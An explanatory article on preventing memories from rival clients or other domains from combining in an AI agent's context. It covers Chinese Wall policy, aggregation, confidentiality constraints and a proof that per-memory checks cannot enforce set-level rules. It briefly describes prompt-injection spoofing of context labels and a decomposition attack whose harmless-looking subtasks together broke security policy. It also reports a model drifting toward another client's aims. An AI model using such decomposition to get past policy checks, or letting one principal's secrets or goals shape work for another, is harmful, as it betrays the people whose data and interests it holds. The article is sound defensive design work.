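# Keeping memories from different domains from combining in an AI agent's context

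## How stored memories reach a language model, and what a domain is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one short piece, or token, at a time. An AI agent is software that runs such a model in a loop. It sends the model a request, carries out the actions the model proposes, such as searching the web or editing a file, and sends the results back for the next step. The model keeps nothing between calls, so apart from what training left in its weights, it has only the text of the current call. This text, called the context, holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the results from the agent's tools. For something the user mentioned last month to affect the model's output today, other software must have saved a record of it and must now copy that record into the context. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores outside the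 model and can use in later sessions. Recall is the process of selecting stored memories and placing them in a context.

Persistent memory is now common in AI assistants. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. A single store therefore holds information from different parts of a person's work and life, with different rules for each. A domain is a body of information with its own rules of use, such as one client's project, one customer's account or a user's health. Some rules apply to single memories, such as a rule that nobody outside the firm may see a particular memory. Others forbid two memories from being in the same context, even if each would be acceptable there alone. Recall software usually approves memories one at a time, so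 it can follow every rule about single memories and still assemble a forbidden combination.

### A consultant with two rival clients

For example, a consultant might advise two carton manufacturers, Alder and Birch, that compete for the same customers. The consultant's assistant is an agent with one memory store that holds three domains.

| Domain | Sample memories |
|---|---|
| Alder | A1: Alder will raise its carton prices by 6% in February. <br> A2: Alder's margin on cartons is 31%. <br> A3: Alder's largest customer renews its contract in March. |
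| Birch | B1: Birch will hold its carton prices until April. <br> B2: Birch loses money on orders below 5,000 cartons. |
| The consultant's practice | P1: Pricing notes run to two pages, with the recommendation first. <br> P2: The practice finishes its pricing note in the first week of the quarter. |

Every quarter the practice writes a pricing note, an internal paper that uses one client's figures to work through the coming quarter. Both clients' contracts permit this use but forbid the practice to combine the client's figures with a competitor's. So when the consultant asks for next quarter's pricing note, the assistant may use Alder's data or Birch's data, but not both, and it may use the practice's own memories with either. In the table, Alder's plan (A1) and Birch's plan (B1) together show that Birch will be the cheaper supplier for two months, and A3 adds that Alder's largest customer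 will be choosing a supplier during those months.

### One memory's path into the context

Memory A1 starts when the consultant tells the assistant in a November conversation that Alder has settled on a 6% rise. Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, measured the running costs of ten memory systems and divided the systems' work into seven stages, from taking in the conversation to maintaining the store. The early stages turn talk into records. Some systems cut the conversation into chunks and index them. Others have a language model extract facts. One of these, Mem0, rewrites each turn of a conversation as short self-contained statements and compares each statement with the memories already in the store to decide whether to add it, update an old memory or delete one. In other systems, the agent's own model decides when to write a memory.

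Extraction can remove a memory's context. The November conversation was plainly about Alder, but the extracted sentence might be "Client will raise carton prices by 6% in February", and from then on only a label can connect it with Alder. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) includes such labels in its account of a well-designed write path, listing a timestamp, a source, a task and a degree of confidence. Commercial services offer similar labels. In AgentCore, the agent platform of Amazon's cloud company AWS, the label is a path like that of a folder on a computer. According to AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory*, the developer writes a template for the path, which can name the user and the session, and the service files each new long-term memory under the resulting path. The path can cover as little as one conversation or as much as the entire store.

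Storage may be a keyword index, a graph of people and things with the relations between them, a database of vectors, or several of these at once. The vector database needs a word of explanation, since it does most to determine which memories meet. A separate model, the embedding model, converts each memory into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. When a request arrives, the system converts the request too and looks for its nearest neighbours. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) gives the conventional step as a formula:

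E\*(q) = top-K of sim(eᵢ, k_q) over all entries eᵢ in the store

Here q is the question, k_q is the question or a query made from it, such as keywords, and sim measures closeness. The system keeps the K entries with the highest scores. Omri and colleagues capped K at ten in their comparison.

That formula does not take ownership into account. For the request "draft next quarter's pricing note", A1 and B1 should both score well, because both are about carton prices in the coming months, and they resemble each other more than either resembles P2. Competitors' secrets tend to be about the same things, so similarity search is likely to retrieve together the very memories that the two contracts keep apart. A better embedding model would not help, because the two memories are similar.

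Some products don't search stored memories. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of what models do with stored memories, uses a simpler design as its basic case: the software copies all of a user's memories into every new conversation. Under that design, A1 and B1 are both in the context of every conversation, whatever the consultant asks.

Careful systems filter search results before adding them to the model's context. In *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish relevance, whether a record can answer the question, from admissibility, whether the system may use it to answer. One of their cases is a question about what a person called Monica chose at a market. The search returned a note about smoked trout and greens from a market visit, which closely fits the topic but belongs to someone else. In their scheme, a memory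 is admissible only if it comes from the right person's or project's records, policy permits the use, and it is not out of date for the purpose of the question. A memory is excluded if it is known to fail any of these conditions, but the verdict stays open if information is missing.

*MAP-Graph* (2026), a memory design for teams of agents, uses a simpler filter. A function CanRead(a, m) returns 1 if agent a may read memory m and 0 if not. The system ranks only the memories for which it returns 1, by similarity multiplied by a trust factor. Filtering first matters because if a missing permission only lowered a memory's score, even by a large amount, a sufficiently similar memory could still rank high despite the restriction.

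Both filters are item checks, which approve or reject each memory without regard to which others get in. Given the consultant's request, either filter correctly passes A1, because the consultant may read it, it is current, and Alder's contract permits its use in a pricing note. The filter also correctly passes B1 on the same grounds.

### The model receives one text

Finally, the software writes the remaining memories into the context. Pulipaka and colleagues express this as p = [M ∥ q], where M is the memories as a block of text, such as a bulleted list, q is the user's request, and ∥ means that one text follows the other. The language model then processes the result as a single sequence.

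A language model has no trustworthy record of where any stretch of text in its context came from. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) explains that instructions, requests and retrieved documents all pass through the same computation, and that the markers separating them are themselves tokens, which anyone who can write into the context can imitate. David C made the same point for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, writing in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Both sources are concerned with attackers who hide commands in documents, but the same limitation affects the consultant, whose problem involves no attacker. The software can write "client: Alder, do not combine" in front of A1, and a good model will often comply,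 but the label is only more text, and nothing in the model guarantees that the output will respect it.

A language model can represent whose information is whose and still be influenced by the wrong person's aims. Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026), in *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, put two clients with opposed aims into one running conversation with a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. In one of their 20 scenarios, client A needs cash within 30 days and client B wants long-term growth. The model had to decide on behalf of one client, choosing between an option that suited that client, one that suited the other, and a compromise. Among cases where it chose correctly with the other client absent, it departed from the current client's aim in 22% of decisions when both were present. Yet a simple classifier, reading the model's internal values in its middle layers, could tell almost without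 error which client a stated aim belonged to. When the experimenters blanked out the other client's aim there, the choices shifted towards the current client. This is one small model, and stronger ones may well do better, but the experiment gives a reason to doubt that clear labels will be enough.

### Kinds of domain

The word "domain" can refer to several kinds of boundary. Pulipaka and colleagues use it for subject areas such as health, work, money and law, intimate relationships, and religious and political beliefs. The concern here is mostly that a memory will be used where it isn't appropriate, as when a user's medical history influences the answer to a question about a spreadsheet. The boundaries between subject areas are unclear, and software usually has to infer the subject area from the wording of a memory.

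Projects have firmer boundaries because the user creates them, but the product determines how separate their memories are. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes two settings. Under project-only memory, chats in a project cannot refer to conversations outside it, and chats outside cannot refer to conversations in the project. Under default memory on several plans, including Plus, Pro and Business, chats in a project can draw on other projects that have the same setting. A consultant on such a plan who set up one project for Alder and one for Birch, and changed nothing else, would have separated the files but not the memory. Anthropic's assistant Claude gives each project its own memory space, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

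Boundaries can also separate people and organisations. Most memory services can file memories by user. When one system serves many customer organisations, each is called a tenant, and its data must be kept separate from other tenants' data. In August 2026, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports flexible namespace variables* that developers could file memories by organisation, tenant, team or any other division that suits the application.

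An audience is a less familiar kind of domain. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) considers a personal agent that takes part in its owner's private chats and group conversations. Filing memories by user does not work well there, because Bob may tell the agent one thing in private and another in front of Alice, and the label "Bob" fits both. Liu therefore attaches to each memory the set of people present when the agent recorded it, and admits the memory to a later conversation only if everyone now present belongs to that set. The agent can then use what Bob said in the group when it talks with him in private, but not what he said in private when it talks with the group. The owner was present when every memory was recorded, so all of them are admissible when the owner is alone with the agent.

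These divisions overlap. Suppose the assistant also stores "Alder's finance director is on sick leave until February", which the consultant heard on a call with Alder's head of sales. The memory belongs to Alder's project, to the subject area of health and to the audience of that call, and a rule about any of the three may apply to it. PersistBench assigns each memory exactly one subject area, which is reasonable for a benchmark but would be a poor design for a real store. Domains can also change. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with persistent state, that even systems that restrict who may use a memory tend to fix the categories at design time. If Alder bought Birch, the consultant's rule would immediately lapse, but the store would still have the old labels.

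Most of these boundaries don't help the consultant, because there is only one user and one tenant, and the consultant is the only audience. Liu's rule would admit A1 and B1 together, which is correct for its purpose. Only the boundary between clients separates them, and completely separating the clients would not express the rule either, because the pricing note may legitimately draw on either side.

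### Three failures that go by the name of leakage

Exposure is the presence of a memory in a context where it should not be, whether or not the answer shows it. Suppose the consultant asks for a memo to Birch's board. No Alder memory belongs in that context, so the presence of A2, Alder's margin, is exposure even if the memo never mentions margins. Wang and colleagues follow each memory from storage to retrieval to exposure, then look separately for its content in the answer, because a memory can reach the context without its content appearing in the answer. Liu counts forbidden facts in the assembled context before any model runs, because a model may answer acceptably despite forbidden input, and a check of the answer would then find nothing.

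Cross-domain leakage happens when a memory from one domain wrongly influences, or appears in, an answer that belongs to another. The memo to Birch might quote Alder's margin outright. It might instead advise Birch to sign up new customers in February without explaining why February, which is also leakage but much harder to spot. Pulipaka and colleagues don't count cases where a memory from another domain helps with the request. Their definition therefore requires a judgment about what was appropriate, and they used another language model to make it.

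A prohibited combination is different from both. In the pricing note, A1 and B1 each passed a correct check, and removing either one would fix the context, so neither can be singled out as the memory that should not have been there. A rule that prohibits a set of memories together is a set-level constraint. A context that violates one is a prohibited context, even when the finished note uses only Alder's figures.

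The discussion below is about prohibited combinations, but most of the measurements come from tests of exposure and cross-domain leakage, which partly apply. Exposure tests measure how reliably a system can keep a given memory out of a context. Any defence against combinations must also be able to do this once it has chosen which of the two memories to drop. The leakage tests show what a model is likely to do with Birch's prices if that defence fails.

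## Writing down which memories may not appear together

Before software can stop Alder's and Birch's figures from meeting in a pricing note, someone has to write the contracts' rule in a form that a program can apply. Let C be the memories in a context. A set-level constraint is a set S of memories that may not all be in C, and a policy is a list of such sets, S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ. The test takes one line:

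C is a prohibited context if Sᵢ ⊆ C for at least one i

Here ⊆ means that every member of the set on its left is also in the set on its right.

The list needs only minimal sets, that is, sets that become harmless as soon as any one memory leaves them. A1, B1 and P1 together break the contracts, but only because A1 and B1 do, so {A1, B1, P1} adds nothing to a list that already has {A1, B1}. For the seven memories in the consultant's store, six pairs make up the whole policy:

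{A1, B1}, {A1, B2}, {A2, B1}, {A2, B2}, {A3, B1}, {A3, B2}

Seven memories can form 128 contexts, counting the empty one. The six pairs rule out 84 and leave 44, including every context that draws on one client and the practice.

Written by domain, the same policy has a single entry, {Alder, Birch}. Let d(m) be the set of domains that memory m came from, and let D(C) be the set of all domains that occur among the memories in C. A context C breaks the rule if D(C) contains both Alder and Birch. If the consultant saves a fourth memory about Alder, the domain rule already covers it, whereas the list by memory needs two new pairs. A memory such as "Birch will undercut Alder from February" belongs to both domains, so the domain rule prohibits it even as the only memory in a context.

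### Conflicts of interest

Financial firms had this problem long before AI agents. A market analyst who learns one company's secrets must not use them when advising a competitor. Firms call the barrier against this a Chinese Wall, and Brewer and Nash turned it into a rule for computers in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989).

Their model sorts information into three levels. Each file concerns one company, all the files on a company form its dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict of interest class. In their example, two oil companies share a class and a bank has its own. A new analyst may open any file. After opening one on Oil Company-A, the analyst can still open that company's other files and the bank's, because the bank is in another class, but can no longer open Oil Company-B's. If the analyst had started with Oil Company-B, Oil Company-A's files would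 be off limits instead.

Write y for a file's company and x for its class. The analyst gets file r if, for every file c that the analyst has already opened,

x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r

A request fails exactly when the analyst has already opened a file from a different company in the same class. Any two companies in a class are therefore a prohibited pair, and a class of k companies contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is one for two carton makers and ten for five car makers. The rule does not determine which company an analyst ends up with, just as the consultant's contracts do not determine whether a pricing note uses Alder's figures or Birch's.

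Brewer and Nash's rule covers everything a person has opened, because people remember. A language model starts each call afresh, so the list above applies to one context at a time. Whether the list should also account for what the user has already read is a question of enforcement. Brewer and Nash also prove that a class of five companies needs at least five analysts for every file to have a reader. An agent can use five contexts instead, which costs much less than employing five analysts.

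Analysts still need to compare a company with its market. Brewer and Nash allow for this with a special dataset of disguised information, which has its own class and is therefore open to everyone. The consultant's P1 and P2 have the same status. They assumed that disguise is possible, but noted that it needs enough data to hide where a figure came from. Data from two carton makers would not be enough, because anyone who knows one price and the average can work out the other.

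Copying can also get information past the wall. Suppose User-A may read Oil Company-A and the bank, while User-B may read Oil Company-B and the bank. If User-A copies Oil Company-A's plans into the bank's files, User-B can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid anyone who can read undisguised information from one company's dataset from writing to another's. An agent copies information this way whenever it saves a summary. A practice memory such as "February is a bad month to buy cartons" could come straight from Alder's price plan.

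Each company in the model belongs to exactly one class, but real markets don't always divide that way. Suppose the consultant takes on a third client, Cedar, which makes bottles, and Alder makes both bottles and cartons. Alder competes with Birch and with Cedar, but Birch and Cedar don't compete with each other. A single class for all three would separate Birch from Cedar unnecessarily, and two classes would both have to contain Alder, which the model doesn't allow. Listing pairs of domains that may not appear together avoids this problem. Here the pairs are {Alder, Birch} and {Alder, Cedar}. A later book chapter, *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, likewise treats conflict of interest as a relation between pairs of companies, and reports a major flaw in Brewer and Nash's original proof.

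### Facts that combine into a secret

Even when nobody is competing, facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together because of what a reader can work out from them. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues reviewed this problem for the US National Computer Security Center in *NCSC Technical Report* (1996). They call it aggregation when a collection of data items has a higher classification than any item in it, and inference when authorised users deduce something they have no right to see.

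They divide aggregation into two kinds. In data association, the link between different things is sensitive. An employee's name and a salary figure may each be harmless, but the fact that this employee earns this salary is sensitive. In cardinal aggregation, the quantity matters. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, observed that releasing a small part of an information resource often carries no risk when releasing a large part does. For the consultant, one of Alder's customer contracts may be harmless in a context where the whole customer list would not be.

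Minimal sets work well for rules about associations between memories, but poorly for limits on quantity. For example, if no context may contain more than five of Alder's 40 customer contracts, the minimal sets are all 3,838,380 groups of six contracts, so the rule has to be written as a count.

The best-known example of association is about identity. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from 1990 census data that five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth together were probably unique for 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people. A set of facts that singles out a person without including a name is called a quasi-identifier. Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars, and it gave names alongside the same three facts. Anyone with that list could use those facts to put names to hospital records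 that had none.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate and found 63% for 2000 and 61% for 1990. Golle could not explain the gap, for want of detail about Sweeney's method, but suspected that the 1990 data gave ages by ZIP code only in five-year bands. Golle's calculation is the easier one to check. The census tables show how many people, n, share a ZIP code, a sex and a year of birth. If births fall evenly over 365 days, a person is the only one in the group with a given birthday with probability

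(364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

because each of the other n − 1 people has to miss that day. For the median American under 50, n was about 200, which gives 58%.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to post an anonymous question on a medical forum. The store holds the user's ZIP code, sex and date of birth in three separate memories, and the policy prohibits combining all three when the agent writes for anonymous publication. That triple may not be minimal, because without sex, n roughly doubles to 400 and the formula still gives about a third. Whether to prohibit ZIP code and date of birth together, even without sex, depends on how much risk the policy's author will accept. If the store keeps only the year of birth, Golle's figure for all three facts falls to 0.2%, so storing less detail can remove the need for the rule.

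### Who receives the information

The same combination of memories can also be right for one reader and wrong for another. This idea is central to contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, explains that under this theory, whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who passes the information on, who receives it, and what the customs of the setting allow, not just on whether the information is secret.

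Suppose a manager's AI assistant remembers that an employee, Dana, has just returned from three months of medical leave and that Dana's sales fell last quarter. The assistant can properly tell the head of department about the leave so they can arrange cover, and about the sales so they can review results. A report that includes both could lead the reader to judge Dana's work by the illness. The company's doctor, however, needs both facts to assess whether Dana's workload is too heavy.

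The list of prohibited sets has to depend on the recipient and the purpose. The pair of memories about Dana is prohibited in reports to the head of department but allowed in referrals to the doctor. Some sets will have only one member. In a memo to Birch's board, for example, {A1}, {A2} and {A3} are each prohibited, and an item check that takes the recipient into account can handle them.

Norms are harder to write down than contracts. Lahjouji and Colaco mention efforts to collect norms from the public and formalise them so that software can check them, but a norm that most people share may still be wrong for Dana.

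### Confidentiality constraints

Database researchers already have a notation that fits most of the problem of writing down which memories may not appear together. *Combining fragmentation and encryption to protect privacy in data storage* (Ciriani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, 2010) studies how to store a table so that sensitive associations between its columns stay hidden. Its method splits the columns into fragments, as few as possible, and encrypts data where necessary. *Fragmentation in presence of data dependencies* (De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues, 2013) defines a confidentiality constraint as a subset of a table's columns. A constraint with one column means that the column's values are sensitive, while a constraint with several means that seeing those columns together is sensitive.

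Their example is a table of patients with three constraints: {SSN} (social security number), {Name, Disease}, and {ZIP, Premium} (ZIP code and insurance price). One acceptable split puts date of birth, ZIP code and disease in one fragment, and insurance, premium and treatment in another. Neither fragment contains all the columns in any constraint, and the two share no column that a reader could use to join them.

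A confidentiality constraint becomes a set-level constraint if contexts replace fragments and memories replace columns, but some information is lost. Every value in a table has a known column and row, so {Name, Disease} means one patient's name and the same patient's disease. A memory is free text, so unless the store records whom it concerns, a rule can't distinguish Andrew's name next to his own illness from Andrew's name next to Bob's illness.

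De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues pair these constraints with visibility constraints, which list what some fragment must show, such as treatment together with premium. An agent's policy needs similar rules. If A2 records Alder's margin as 31% and a later memory corrects it to exclude delivery costs, A2 should appear only with its correction. A list of prohibited sets can't express this rule, because adding memories never makes a prohibited context acceptable, whereas here adding the correction does.

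### What a ban on all mixing would cost

A simpler policy would forbid any two domains from sharing a context. In the consultant's store, that would allow 14 of 128 contexts instead of 44, and the note on Alder's prices would lose P1 and P2, which hold its format and deadline.

In *MemoryCD*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much memories from one domain help in another. Their benchmark uses years of real Amazon reviews. A model receives a user's past reviews and predicts how many stars, from one to five, the user gave another product. For home and kitchen products, GPT-5's average error was 0.43 stars with no memories and 0.30 with the same user's reviews of electronics. Claude Sonnet 4's error fell from 0.9 to 0.55. Reviews of books helped little. GPT-5 was best at ranking products by likely appeal when it had reviews of books, electronics and personal care products together,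 but for predicting stars, electronics reviews alone often worked better than all three together.

Newer models have since replaced these two, product reviews are very different from client secrets, and Zhang and colleagues did not test privacy. But their explanation of the result is still relevant. Electronics reviews help with kitchen products because the same concerns, such as brand and durability, apply to both. Mixing two domains is therefore more useful when they have more in common, and Alder and Birch have a great deal in common. Birch's prices would improve the note on Alder, which is why the contracts forbid using them. A system that learned from experience which domains to combine would learn to combine these two, so the prohibition has to come from the contracts.

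### Choosing the form of the rule

Rules about whole domains are short and also cover future memories. But they depend on every memory being labeled correctly, and they block harmless pairs. For example, the rule {Alder, Birch} prevents the two companies' street addresses from appearing in the same context. Rules about individual memories can allow that pair, but someone has to compare each new memory with the old ones.

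A rule by kind of memory, such as one that bars Alder prices from appearing with Birch prices, keeps A1 and B1 apart but still allows A3 with B1. Together, A3 and B1 show that Alder's largest customer will be choosing a supplier in March, while Birch is still holding its prices. The domain rule blocks both pairs. Narrower rules are worth having only where their author can see clearly what they let through.

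Prohibited pairs are enough to describe conflicts of interest, but identifying a person can take three or more facts. Software that accepts only pairs can still block a triple by prohibiting one of the pairs inside it, though this also blocks some harmless contexts. For the anonymous forum post, prohibiting {ZIP code, date of birth} is probably worthwhile anyway.

A policy could instead list the combinations it allows, but that list can be much longer than a list of prohibited pairs. Brewer and Nash considered three classes of three companies each, to see whether fixed permissions of the kind used in military systems could express their rule. There are 27 ways to take one company from each class, compared with nine prohibited pairs, and an administrator has to assign each analyst one of the 27 in advance. With ten pairs of rival clients, there are 1,024 allowed combinations and ten prohibited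 pairs.

Allowed lists do have a safer default. If the practice takes on another carton maker and nobody updates the policy, a list of prohibited pairs lets the new client's data mix with Alder's, while a list of allowed combinations keeps them apart. A policy can have most of that safety without the long list if it treats any two client domains as incompatible until someone clears them, and the practice's own domain as compatible with every client. This seems the best starting point for client work. The consultant's policy might then look like this.

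| Where it applies | What may not be together |
|---|---|
| Every context | Any two client domains, unless the consultant has cleared the pair |
| Anything for Birch to read | {Alder} |
| Anything for Alder to read | {Birch} |
| Every context | More than five of Alder's customer contracts |
| Anonymous posts | {the consultant's ZIP code, the consultant's date of birth} |

### Inferences that nobody has listed

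No author can foresee every dangerous combination of memories. A store of 1,000 memories has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and whether a combination is dangerous depends on what the reader already knows. Ashby and colleagues explain that database researchers often handle this problem with the closed-world assumption, which considers only inferences from information in the database, but that real adversaries also use specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense. The assumption fits a language model even worse, because the model can draw on a great deal of public knowledge in every context. For example, "Leaves work at three every Thursday" looks harmless alone, but combined with a clinic's published opening hours it could suggest a regular medical appointment.

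Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, considers how to decide whether a user who may see each source may also see a result made from all of them, and calls the problem "genuinely unsolved in the general case". Tallam gives three reasons why agents make it harder. A neural network combines the sources, and nobody has a formal specification of its behaviour. An agent may find new sources as it works, so the set isn't known in advance. And the user may not know which sources went into the result. Tallam also cites an attack that split a legitimate request into subtasks that were each harmless but together broke security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

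The objection is strong against rules about inference but much weaker against rules about obligation. The rule {Alder, Birch} follows from two contracts, and it is complete even if nobody can say what a reader would deduce from A3 and B1. Domain rules also block many unforeseen inferences, because a deduction that needs both an Alder memory and a Birch memory is impossible within one context.

For the rest, one approach is to name the secret itself. Motro and colleagues argue that it should be possible to state the secrets a database must protect and to control disclosure based on them. The consultant could name one secret, "which client will be cheaper in February", instead of finding every pair of memories that reveals it. Something would still have to judge whether a given context reveals the secret. For free text, that would probably be another language model, which would make errors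 of its own.

Another approach is to write down which facts reveal others. De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues add data dependencies to their constraints, such as {Birth, ZIP} → Name and {Treatment} → Disease, where the facts on the left reveal something about the fact on the right. Under these dependencies, the split that looked acceptable fails in two ways. The fragment with date of birth, ZIP code and disease now reveals name and disease together. And because treatment hints at disease, a reader can match the two fragments row by row and join ZIP code to premium. Rewriting the constraints to include the clues would fix the first failure but not the second, since no dependency leads to ZIP code or premium. With this method, whoever writes the constraints does not have to list every consequence but still has to know the dependencies. A free-text store also has no columns to attach them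 to.

Tallam proposes limiting which resources may combine, tracking how each one contributes to the result, and keeping the contributing sources open to inspection afterwards. Inspecting those sources can help improve a list of prohibited sets. If Birch complains that a note gave away its plans, the consultant can find which memories were in the context and add the missing set to the list, but only if the system recorded them.

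## Why approving memories one by one cannot enforce such a rule

Most recall software applies its rules through an item check, which may be a lookup in a permissions table or a language model that reads the memory alongside the request. The argument below applies to both, because it requires only that the decision on each memory not depend on which other memories are admitted.

### The proof

Suppose the check approves a group of memories G for a given user and request. The search then fills the context from G. Its choice depends on the wording of the request, the embedding model and the limit K, none of which the check controls. Any selection from G can therefore reach the model, so approving G amounts to approving every subset of G.

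A check matches the policy exactly if it lets through every context the policy allows and none it prohibits. Take a minimal prohibited set with at least two members, such as {A1, B1}.

1. Since the set is minimal, the policy allows a context that holds A1 without B1, and one that holds B1 without A1.
2. To let those contexts through, the check has to approve A1 and it has to approve B1.
3. Both memories are then in G, so the check also lets through the context that holds both, which the policy prohibits.

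The same argument applies to a triple or any larger set, so an item check can match a policy exactly only if every minimal prohibited set has a single member. When that condition holds, an exact check only has to reject the memories in those sets and approve all others.

With a pair like {A1, B1}, the check must either approve both memories, which lets the pair through whenever the search returns both, or always reject one of them, even for contexts where it would do no harm. A more capable model as the checker would still approve both, because each is admissible on its own. Random approval does not help either, because if the check approves A1 with probability p and, independently, B1 with probability r, both pass with probability pr, which is zero only if one of them never passes.

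Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a parallel result about the capabilities of AI agents, such as searching for flights or reading a user's profile. Some capabilities become available only when an agent has several others at once. In Spera's smallest example, two capabilities together unlock a third, forbidden one. An agent with only one of the two is safe, but two agents that each have a different one are unsafe when they work together. Every subset of a safe set is safe, but the union of two safe sets may not be. Memory policies have the same structure, since the policy allows {A1} and {B1} but prohibits their union. An item check cannot reproduce this structure, because the union of any two subsets of G is also a subset of G.

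Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, but argues that it matters for what it implies about systems built from separately checked parts. Spera examined 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results together. These were ordinary task steps that did not involve secrets, but they suggest that agents routinely combine results.

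### What a safe item check gives up

Suppose the consultant's store grows to four memories in each domain, twelve in all. Twelve memories can form 2¹² = 4,096 contexts. A context breaks the contracts if it has at least one Alder memory and at least one Birch memory. There are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways to choose one or more of Alder's memories, 15 ways to do the same for Birch, and 16 ways to choose any number of the practice's, including none:

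15 × 15 × 16 = 3,600 prohibited contexts

The policy permits the other 496. To be safe, an item check has to reject every Alder memory or every Birch memory, because approving one from each client makes a prohibited context possible. At best, it approves one client's four memories and the practice's four, which allows 2⁸ = 256 contexts. This blocks all 240 permitted contexts that use the other client's memories.

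| Memories the item check approves | Permitted contexts it lets through | Prohibited contexts it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 496 | 3,600 |
| Alder's four and the practice's four | 256 | 0 |
| The same eight and B1 | 272 | 240 |
| The practice's four | 16 | 0 |

Approving a single Birch memory, B1, makes possible 16 more permitted contexts, which combine B1 with some selection of the practice's memories, but also 240 prohibited ones.

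The loss grows with the number of clients. With ten clients who all compete with one another, and four memories for each, the policy permits 16 × (1 + 10 × 15) = 2,416 contexts. A safe item check still allows only 256 of them, about 11%.

These counts treat all contexts as equally likely, but a typical search returns a handful of memories. Five memories drawn at random from the twelve would break the rule by mixing Alder with Birch in 680 of 792 possible draws, or 86%. Similarity search doesn't draw at random, but for a request about carton prices it should favour the price memories of both clients.

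### Comparing each memory with the request

Many item checks take the request into account. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, for example, an outdated record of someone's medication is inadmissible when the question is what the person takes now, but admissible when the question is how the treatment changed. G then depends on the request, and the proof applies to each request separately. Their scheme can also leave a verdict open, but the proof still applies because the software must eventually either put the memory in the context or leave it out.

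An obvious repair for domain rules is for the software to give the request its own domain, q, and admit a memory m only if every domain in d(m) is compatible with q. If the consultant asks what Alder has decided about February, q is Alder, so the check correctly admits memories from Alder and the practice and rejects Birch's. The repair works whenever the domains compatible with q are also compatible with one another.

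The pricing note fails that condition. "Draft next quarter's pricing note" names no client, so its domain is the practice, which is compatible with both clients. The check therefore admits both A1, from Alder, and B1, from Birch, without comparing Alder with Birch. Compatibility is not transitive, so two domains can each be compatible with a third but not with each other.

In Brewer and Nash's example, the bank is likewise compatible with both Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B, so a check against only the subject of the request would admit both oil companies' files for a question about the bank. Their rule avoids this mistake by comparing each new file with every file the analyst has already opened.

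One way to save the repair is to declare the practice incompatible with its clients, but the note would then lose P1 and P2, as it would under a ban on all mixing. Another is to make the consultant name a client. A request for "the pricing note, using Alder's figures" allows 256 possible contexts, and the same request for Birch also allows 256. Both counts include the 16 contexts that use only the practice's memories or none at all, so together the requests cover 256 + 256 − 16 = 496 contexts, which is everything the policy permits. Once someone has chosen the client, an item check excludes nothing the policy permits for that client. But the item check cannot choose the client, because that decision concerns the whole set. The consultant can choose by hand, or an algorithm that looks at the whole set can choose as the software assembles the context.

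Memories from two clients can combine even when each search names only one client, because an agent often searches several times during a task. When asked to plan January, the consultant's assistant might search for Alder's deadlines and then for Birch's. The check correctly admits Alder's memories to the first search and Birch's to the second, and both sets of results stay in the context. To prevent this, the check would have to compare each memory with what is already in the context, so it would no longer be approving memories one by one.

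A check can also fail this way when a single model reads all the memories together. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tests a design in which one call to a language model receives the request and every recalled memory, so the model can detect when two memories contradict each other. The model assigns attributes to each memory, or to each part of one, such as whom it concerns and whether it is still current. Fixed code then uses those attributes to decide whether to admit that memory. None of the attributes described in the paper means "only if A1 stays out". A1 and B1 would presumably receive the same attributes for the pricing note, and the code would then admit both or reject both.

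The design was built to reduce cross-domain leakage, and on one model, Qwen3.7-Max, it did so by 29.5 percentage points compared with inserting every recalled memory word for word. On a separate benchmark, though, the rate at which the model failed to use a preference it should have used rose by 5.3 points in one version of the design and 7.6 in another. A check on individual memories can become safer only by excluding more of them, and some of those will be useful.

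### Rules that an item check can enforce

Item checks suffice for rules about who may see each memory. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) gives a typical form. A function Read returns 1 if a given user and agent may read a document d and 0 if they may not, taking into account the document's classification, its list of permitted readers, its scope and the purpose of the request. The context is admissible only when

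∏ Read(d) = 1, taken over every document d in the context

A product of ones and zeros is 1 only if every factor is 1, so a context is inadmissible if and only if it contains a forbidden document. Under this rule every minimal prohibited set has one member, so checking documents one by one enforces the policy exactly. The read permission in *MAP-Graph* is a rule of this kind, as are Liu's rule about who was present when the agent recorded a memory and any rule that bars expired or deleted memories.

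An item check that knows who will read the output can therefore enforce the part of the consultant's policy that keeps Alder's information out of text for Birch, and the reverse. It could enforce the limit of five customer contracts only by approving the same five of the 40 every time and always rejecting the other 35.

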